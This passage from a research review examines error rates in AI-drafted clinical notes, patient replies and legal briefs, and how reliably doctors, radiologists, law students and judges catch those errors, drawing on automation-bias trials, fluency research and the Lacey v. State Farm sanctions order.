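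In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) report 127 errors across 31 of 44 AI-drafted notes. Medical residents read aloud scripts made from 11 real consultations while one of two commercial scribes listened, then checked the drafts for errors. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI scribes on 14 simulated consultations. Clinical experts had listed the key facts that belonged in each note, and the researchers checked the scribes' notes for each fact. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong, or about 21% when the only free product is excluded. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.

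On average, three errors per consultation could have caused moderate to severe harm. The most dangerous error involved a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor ordered immediate hospital admission and intravenous antibiotics, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

| Study | Who looked for errors | What they counted | Share with an error | Omissions among the errors |
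|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | residents who had read the scripts | notes | 70% | 54% and 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | researchers with a checklist | key facts | 26.3% | 76.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | doctors | sentences | 1.47% invented, 3.45% omitted | not comparable |
| *One note in three*, strict | AI models told to refute | notes | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| *One note in three*, lenient | AI model told to be lenient | notes (sample) | 96.5% | 28.2% |

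Estimates differ most for omissions. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies, and attribute the difference to their method. Their reviewers verified only 6.1% of the possible errors from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for invented content. Reviewers can easily check whether a fact appears in a transcript, but they have to use judgement to decide whether it belonged in the note. They also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where the next doctor might not look for it.

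This explains only part of the gap. Only 31.1% of the candidates in the sample were omissions, so the share would have stayed well below 54% even if the reviewers had accepted every candidate. The rest of the difference must come from how errors were searched for or from the scribes. A checklist of facts that should be in the note is very good at revealing omissions, but it won't include a symptom the scribe invented. The product matters too, since Biro and colleagues used the same method for both products they studied and the omission shares still differed by 29 percentage points.

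Two studies that count errors in the same way can produce similar rates. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and the doctors in the Davis pilot reported an omission in 18% of theirs.

Researchers also have to decide what the scribe could have known. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. It left out 10 details when it had video and 358 when it had only sound, probably because patients often show a box without reading the label aloud. In that case, a reviewer who compares the note with the audio would find nothing missing, but the doctor who saw the box would notice the omission.

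Overall quality ratings can hide omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from all six products it tested as good to excellent, but still reported persistent omissions. Methods vary widely between studies, which helps explain why *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

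### Do people write better notes?

An error rate for AI scribes is little help in deciding whether clinics should use them unless there is a comparable rate for the notes they replace. Fox and colleagues did not include clinicians' notes, but they cite a study by a vendor, Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. If those figures are right, most of the apparent problem existed before the scribe. But the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question, and they may have mistaken facts that physicians added from patients' files for invented ones.

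In the largest comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians outperformed AI scribes more clearly. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study led by Ashok Reddy, in which 11 AI scribes and a group of clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Raters who did not know the source of each note consistently scored the AI notes lower. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

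Some recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician mentions accents, background noise and a visit in which both people wore masks. These conditions occur in real clinics, but five visits are too few to show how much each one matters. The clinicians worked from recordings for a study, and a doctor with patients waiting might write a worse note. The scores cover organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they cannot be converted into a count of material errors.

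The difference is smaller for handoff notes, which emergency doctors use when transferring a patient to the hospital team. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers gave full marks for correctness to 65% of the AI-written summaries and 91% of the physicians'. Anderson and colleagues report that none of the AI's errors in that study posed a critical safety risk.

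*Ambient scribe in general practice* compared scribe notes with notes GPs wrote themselves. The scribe's notes were generally longer but recorded fewer symptoms. GPs often did not say their examination findings aloud in enough detail for the scribe to pick up, so they had to add them by hand. Even then, the scribe's notes contained fewer findings than the GPs' own.

Asgari and colleagues reach the more favourable conclusion that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. However, they compared their results with earlier publications, and such comparisons are unreliable because error rates depend on the review standard. The same problem affects signed dictated notes, for which Anderson and colleagues cite error rates from 4.8% to 71%. A vendor could therefore make almost any AI scribe look good or bad by choosing a different human baseline.

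Human errors may also differ in kind from AI errors. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, write that software does not get tired but may confidently record a drug nobody mentioned. They leave open whether the two kinds of error carry the same risks, and add that exhausted clinicians make mistakes that scribes might prevent. For approved errors, the fairest comparison would be between a note the doctor wrote and an AI draft the same doctor had corrected. Most of these studies, however, judged the AI notes before any correction.

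### Draft replies and legal research

Other clinical drafts contain serious errors too. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which 7.1% of AI-written answers to patients' messages carried a risk of severe harm and 0.6% a risk of death. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe a Korean project in which experts rated most AI drafts positively but judged that about one in six pre-anaesthetic assessments had a negative effect on clinical decisions.

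The best-known figures for lawyers come from a Stanford study of research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. The UNC Law Library cites the study (Magesh et al., 2025) for hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because vendors have had time to change the models and how the tools search. The library also cites a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision as an example of the problem, but a single case does not provide a rate for today's products.

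The figures describe individual answers to research questions, and a brief may depend on several. If a lawyer used five answers for each brief, and each answer had an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination, 61% of briefs would use at least one faulty answer. At 33%, the share would be 86%. A faulty answer would not always lead to a material error, because the lawyer might use only the correct part.

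A rate per citation can be equally misleading. If errors were independent, the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 would put at least one invented or garbled citation in about half of all drafts with ten citations. But errors probably cluster on obscure points of law like Lee's, so more briefs than that would have none, and others would have several.

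## How many errors do professionals catch when tested?

Researchers usually measure the catch rate by planting errors in drafts, giving the drafts to professionals and checking which errors remain.

Few researchers have tested how many errors professionals catch in drafted text. More have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from an AI system, such as a mistaken diagnosis. The two tasks overlap, but a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis already knows there is a question to answer, while a doctor reviewing a complete-looking reply to a patient first has to notice that something in it may need questioning.

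### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

The closest test for clinicians is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can edit, send or discard. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before they "sent" it, and the researchers checked whether they had removed the errors.

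Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis draft, and only one addressed the errors in all four.

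Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, so some may hardly have read them. But at least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth edited the draft and left the error in place.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no such error, but 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply.

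The researchers suspect that a run of sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show that automation bias caused the misses because it had no comparison group who wrote replies from scratch.

The catch rate is also imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the share of similar physicians who would miss it could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%. Four errors are too few to compare types of error. The misspelling also may not have been material if patients could still recognise the drug.

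Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on AI scribes' notes. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes skills that trainee doctors need for working with scribes, points out that studies of scribes in use focus on documentation time and workload and do not measure whether clinicians catch the errors. The result for draft replies is a doubtful substitute. The physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message, which made checking easier than it is for a note on a conversation that has ended, though a doctor who reviews a scribe's note took part in that conversation.

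### Does training in AI protect doctors?

If doctors miss errors because they trust AI too much, teaching them about its weaknesses might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

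Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half had access to the unaltered recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

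Three reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they listed, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

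These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If they did as well as the first group on those three, their first choice was correct only about 62% of the time on the others. That figure is not a catch rate, because some physicians never opened the recommendations and so never saw the errors.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. But physicians who had recently learned to question AI output still did worse when that output was wrong, which is evidence that such a course is not a sufficient safeguard.

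A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It gave one group two cues.

One cue stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The traffic light gave no diagnosis, so some physicians evidently knew enough to reject a bad recommendation once they had a reason to examine it more closely.

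### Seniority, specialty and explanations

Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They saw suggested categories from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, twelve were wrong.

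| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, so they were not simply copying the machine. But when the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for only two or three of the 12 mammograms, and the very experienced ones for five or six. Bad advice did not cause the whole difference in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions, because the radiologists would have misread some of the images with no suggestion at all.

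*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below baseline. It reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, according to the review, so hospitals and law firms that leave the first check to junior staff are relying on the people most likely to accept an error.

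Explanations from the software seem to offer less protection than experience. In a randomised study cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study cited in that paper, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A highlighted area on a scan may show a doctor what influenced the software, but the doctor still has to work out whether the conclusion follows.

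### How average accuracy can rise while new errors appear

Other trials have found that doctors are more accurate with AI assistance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

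*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses of written cases. The 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with access to it must have left much of its good advice unused, so a reviewer can also lose accuracy by trusting AI too little.

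Bokov and colleagues describe more favourable results from later studies. In a 2025 trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In 2026, reviews that pooled such studies found average gains in several diagnostic outcomes, but the effects varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

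Some trials are designed without AI errors, so participants have none to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show how participants would perform with a tool that is sometimes wrong.

Trials with average gains and trials with planted errors are nevertheless compatible. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, g the doctors' accuracy when it is right, and b their accuracy when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

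p × g + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose doctors diagnose 74% of cases correctly without AI, 85% with good AI advice and 40% with bad advice. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the doctors' accuracy rises to 80.5%, so 65 more patients in every 1,000 get the right diagnosis. This is the net result of 99 errors prevented and 34 added. Of the 900 patients whose doctors receive good advice, 765 get the right diagnosis instead of 666. Of the 100 whose doctors receive bad advice, 40 do instead of 74, assuming these cases are no harder than the rest.

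If an experiment gave the same doctors bad advice in half the cases, their accuracy would be 62.5%, below the 74% they manage alone. With these hypothetical numbers, the AI has to be right in about 76% of cases before it helps on average. Such an experiment can show how doctors respond to bad advice, but the doctors' overall accuracy does not predict whether a more reliable system would help or harm patients on balance.

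A health service might reasonably accept 34 new errors to prevent 99. The patients harmed by bad advice would still have a legitimate complaint, because a doctor working without AI would have diagnosed some of them correctly.

### Law students and the missing test of lawyers

No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors practising lawyers catch in an AI draft. Researchers have mostly recruited law students, and mostly tested whether AI makes their work faster or better.

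*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 improved students' results on simple multiple-choice exam questions but not on complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) gave students realistic legal tasks and found that GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested AI highlighting and AI summaries with 206 students reading legal complaints. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

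A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, is more directly relevant to approved errors. Students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that both tools substantially improved the work in four of the six tasks. But AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that o1-preview introduced new hallucinations, while the rate with Vincent AI was about the same as with no AI.

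The researchers must have counted hallucinations in the work students handed in, since the group without AI had no AI output to examine. The invented content in the o1-preview group had therefore remained after whatever checking the students did. These errors are similar to approved errors, but a catch rate can't be calculated from them because the count leaves out any hallucinations that students removed before handing in their work.

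More recent tools have produced larger average gains. In a 2026 trial of about 100 students at the University of Minnesota, AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. However, TaxProf Blog reports that using AI early tended to improve weak first drafts but make excellent ones worse.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well people with legal training check AI output. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. To get one in California, a company that has bought a debt must meet a list of legal requirements, such as proving who owned the debt and when the debtor last paid. The researchers built an AI assistant that assesses whether a case file meets each requirement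 and quotes the passages it relied on.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then asked each to review 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use the assistant. The researchers did not plant any errors. They compared the students' decisions with those of trained annotators, at least two of whom had to agree on each answer.

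With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. The results for serious defects are less certain, because each group had only 11 reviews of cases with a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Unassisted students rejected 8 of these (73%) and assisted students rejected 9 (82%).

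The gain was larger when the company had asked for too much money. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 such errors, compared with 11 for those without it. When the problem was the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19, one fewer than those without it. A single catch rate would hide this difference, which matters to a court because an inflated debt and a poorly documented address have very different consequences.

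Reviewing a case file with an AI assistant also differs from reviewing an AI-written brief. The assistant's software discarded any quotation it could not find in the file, so students did not have to check whether quoted passages existed. Feldman and Wilkins had no such assurance that their citations were real. Worledge and colleagues mention a study with practising lawyers, but it involved four specialists in software licensing and did not quantify changes in accuracy.

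Researchers could test how many errors lawyers catch by giving them an AI-written brief that contains an invented case, a false quotation from a real case and a genuine case that does not support the point it is cited for. The lawyers would have their usual databases and a realistic deadline. Researchers could also tell half of them that a junior colleague wrote the brief, to see whether lawyers check AI drafts less carefully than human ones.

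### How far do the experiments apply to real work?

People in an experiment know that their mistakes won't harm a patient or lead a judge to fine them. Some may take less care as a result, while others may take more because researchers are watching. Experiments could therefore understate or overstate how many errors professionals catch in practice, and the direction could differ between studies.

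The Los Angeles court that supplied the default judgment cases allows a rare comparison with real work. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly selected requests for default judgment. The court had granted all of them, including six with defects that should have blocked the judgment. Unassisted students rejected 73% of cases with such defects, but they had a checklist and ten minutes per case, while the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The students were also more likely to reject cases in general, and wrongly rejected 18% of those without a blocking defect. Six cases is a small sample, but it gives reason to doubt that professionals with a heavy workload would match the results of an experiment.

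Some clinical evidence is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. If they rejected the rest, they caught about three quarters of the errors, more than twice the rate of the physicians who reviewed draft replies. In the older research on dictated notes, human review removed the serious errors from about seven in eight of the notes that had them.

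Clinicians can compare a computer's reading with the heart tracing, and doctors can often remember what they dictated, so it is risky to apply one catch rate to every kind of document. The one-third figure is a reasonable warning about draft replies, but a hospital should not use it to estimate how many errors remain in its notes or letters.

Real errors are also likely to be rarer than planted ones. More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment with draft replies were faulty, while about 7% of the AI-written replies in the study that Anderson and colleagues cite carried a risk of severe harm. If clinicians used every draft but caught and fixed a third of these errors, almost five of every 100 replies sent would still carry that risk.

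Clinicians do not send every draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers two studies of live systems in which staff used 12% and 20% of the drafts. Staff may have discarded many of the worst drafts, which would lower the number of approved errors but would not show up in a catch rate for the drafts they kept. An experiment that asks physicians to edit each draft gives them less reason to discard it and write their own.

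Written cases also simplify clinical work by presenting facts that someone has already selected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used such cases or similarly structured tasks. In its own trial, AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and the researchers also saw signs of over-reliance there.

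In practice, clinicians may also leave some AI output unchecked. In the survey in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported an average verification rate of 70%. If reviewers checked 70% of the text and caught 80% of the errors in that portion, they would catch 56% of all errors, assuming errors were evenly spread. Clinicians may do better by focusing on doses and other passages where they expect mistakes, but the survey doesn't show whether they left text unchecked for that reason or out of complacency. Those who trusted the tools more reported checking less completely, while those who had already encountered errors reported checking more completely.

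## Why does fluent text weaken checking?

Reviewers who cannot check every sentence have to decide which ones look doubtful. They judge partly by whether the text reads well, follows the expected structure and gives citations in the right form. These signs were fairly reliable when people wrote the drafts. A lawyer who gave a volume, page and year had usually looked up the decision, and clumsy writing was often a sign of hurried research.

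*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with costly signalling, the theory that a sign is trustworthy only if it is hard to fake. Good prose used to take education and editing, so it was some evidence of competence, though imperfect. A language model can produce it easily, whether or not the content is true.

Suppose half of all briefs are carefully researched and half are not, and that 80% of the careful briefs but only 20% of the careless ones are well written. A partner who reads a well-written brief can then be 80% confident that the research was careful. If AI polishes the drafts so that 95% of both kinds are well written, good prose no longer helps her distinguish them, and her confidence should fall to 50%. If she still relies on the old 80%, she will be overconfident in the research.

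Most sentences in an AI draft may well be right, but the wrong ones read just as smoothly. For example, in the note that listed olmesartan instead of irbesartan, the wrong drug was spelled correctly. *AI Scribing* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of teaching slides for doctors, cites proofreading research in which people found wrong words harder to detect than misspellings.

### Experiments on ease and truth

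Psychologists first studied this effect by repeating statements. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the others.

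Repeated statements seem truer, according to the usual explanation, because people process them more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested ease without repetition by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. The students judged the less legible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly legible ones significantly more often.

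The effect of colour contrast was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, put it at d = 0.13, meaning that the two average ratings were 0.13 standard deviations apart. If ratings followed a bell curve, about 55% of the ratings for legible statements would be above the average for the others, compared with 50% if colour made no difference. For repetition, they cite a meta-analysis of 70 studies with an average effect of d = 0.49, which means that about 69% of the ratings for repeated statements would be above the average for new ones.

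Studies of legibility have also given inconsistent results. Silva and colleagues list effects from 0.12 to 1.65, and *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) failed to replicate one of the larger ones. In its two online studies, people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer.

Repetition is therefore the firmer finding. It is also the closer comparison, because AI drafts are easy to read for their familiar wording, not their colour. A language model produces likely sequences of words, so a lawyer or doctor has read many similar sentences before. However, the experiments repeated the same claim, whereas an invented case is a new claim in a familiar style. Research on rhyme comes closer to this. Silva and colleagues cite a study in which people judged rhyming statements truer than versions that didn't rhyme.

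People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants first judged statements that were obviously true or false and received feedback after each one. All the false statements were in high-contrast text. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they rated the less legible ones as truer. Silva and colleagues found this reversal harder to produce when the ease came from repeating statements.

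Professionals seldom get feedback on the errors they approve. A doctor who approves a wrong dose, for example, may never hear about it. Even with feedback, they may only partly correct their reliance on AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for answers to scientific reasoning questions, and people relied less on an assistant that had been wrong before. But after four consistent errors, it still persuaded them 61% of the time, and true claims were no more persuasive overall than false ones.

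### Does expertise protect the reader?

Students guessing about unfamiliar cities had little to go on except how the sentence felt to read. Professionals know their field, but Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. Psychologists had long assumed that knowledge would protect people, so that someone who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean would not come to believe it is the Atlantic by reading that claim twice.

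Schmidt and Heck (2024) describe two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In one, people consult their knowledge first and fall back on fluency when they have none. In the other, they use their knowledge only when they are not already relying on fluency. The order matters a great deal for experts. Suppose an expert knows the relevant fact 90% of the time, follows fluency 30% of the time when it comes into play, and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. She would accept 6.5% of fluent false statements if she consulted her knowledge first, but 33.5% if fluency came first.

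These percentages are hypothetical, and Schmidt and Heck stress that the models depend on auxiliary assumptions. More expertise may not always help. Ozubko and Fugelsang cite a 1989 study in which repetition had no effect in fields that participants said they knew nothing about. If that is right, repetition persuades people only if they have some familiarity with the subject.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes should offer some protection. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) reports that repetition had less effect on people who expected falsehoods. But Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite research in which people underestimated how much repetition affected their own judgments. A general warning may also fail to change how people treat a particular document. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which warnings reduced people's trust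 in AI overall but not their reliance on particular misleading articles.

Experts do sometimes notice when polished writing lacks substance. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers often judged submissions written with AI help to be more polished but less substantive. The reviewers also misidentified which submissions involved AI and thought less of those they suspected, so suspicion may explain part of their judgment. Even a lawyer who senses that a brief lacks substance still doesn't know which quotation is invented.

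Zhang and colleagues tested readers more directly. Without a signal to help them, the 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference well within chance. Readers could not tell the two apart, but the study did not compare fluent fabrications with badly written ones, so it does not show that fluency was the reason.

The laboratory experiments make it plausible that fluency misleads professionals, but they don't measure how many errors professionals miss because of it. Most of the experiments used single sentences and gave participants no source to consult. A lawyer with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists, so the more important effect of fluency may be that she doesn't think to check.

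### *Lacey v. State Farm*: a brief that persuaded its reader

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, described this experience as a reader in *Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Co.*, a 2025 order from the federal court for the Central District of California. The court had appointed him special master, an outside expert who handles part of a case, to resolve a dispute over which documents the insurer could withhold as legally privileged. On April 14, 2025, he received a ten-page brief from Jacquelyn Lacey's lawyers at the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates.

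Two of the brief's authorities addressed exactly the question Wilner had to decide. The brief quoted *National Steel Products*, a real California decision, for the rule that an insurer's internal claims file is privileged only if a lawyer wrote it or directed its preparation. It also quoted *Booth v. Allstate* for the principle that an insurer cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Wilner was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" and went to Westlaw to read more. The quotation was not in *National Steel Products*, and he could not find *Booth* at all.

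He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock that afternoon. At roughly the same time, they submitted a second version, supposedly to correct the placement of some screenshots, in which the invented quotation now had a string of stray letters. A proofreader would have deleted the letters and kept the quotation. Two hours later, the lawyers submitted a third version without the two items he had queried, and an associate at K&L Gates explained that the items had been "inadvertently included".

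The third version still contained about half a dozen errors. Wilner learned of them only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and review every citation. In the end, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, though he considered incorrect page numbers a minor fault.

A lawyer at Ellis George had used several AI tools to produce an outline, and K&L Gates had used it in the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know AI was involved and had not asked. Wilner struck the briefs, denied Lacey's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

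Wilner was an experienced judge reading closely on a subject he had been appointed to decide, but the false authorities still convinced him at first. His knowledge of the law helped him little because, as he acknowledged, the invented authorities were close to the real law. He found two of them only because he looked up the sources. He did so partly because the authorities were so useful to his decision, and he said he had nearly included them in his own order. A reader who was merely satisfied with the brief would have had less reason to check Westlaw.

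### When a citation looks supportive

A search was enough for Wilner to reject *Booth*. A real source that does not establish the point is harder to reject, because a reader who opens it finds a genuine document on the right subject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors respond to such sources. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and lists the passages it used.

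Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage supported it, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. They could then keep or change their own answer.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Individually, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

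The decisions in which CORA and the physician disagreed, and one of them was right, show how much the citations mattered:

| Situation | What the physician did | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

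When CORA was wrong, the physicians nearly always kept their correct answer if they saw no support for CORA's. When they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they gave up the correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

The percentages are imprecise because there were only 48 such decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92% figure. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or somewhat larger than 57 points.

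A more serious limitation is that Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already unsure of their own choice might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, and those would receive more favourable ratings and persuade more physicians even if the citations had no influence. The study therefore shows that perceived support was associated with switching to CORA's answer, but it does not show that perceived support caused the switch.

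Other research cited by Chanda and colleagues makes a causal effect more likely. In one study, citations increased people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. However, the participants were not experts, and people who say they trust an answer may not act on it. In another study, heatmaps on medical images made radiologists quicker to defer to both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses.

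Chanda and colleagues also did not include a group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so they cannot say whether the citations did more harm than good. The physicians had reason to take the citations seriously, because on questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supportive citation and 65.8% otherwise. By the paper's counts, only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had apparently agreed with the physician, so some people change a right answer merely because they are asked to think again.

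Still, none of the passages can have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians accepted passages that were about the right disease or drug but lacked the decisive evidence. A lawyer who looks up a citation and finds a real case on the right area of law could similarly be reassured about a false point.

Counting the sources that match an AI answer can't replace reading them. Zhang and colleagues used software to score 200 AI answers by how much matching material it found on the web. The score was no better than chance at separating invented answers from the rest, because popular misconceptions also have plenty of sources.

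### Why omissions are harder still
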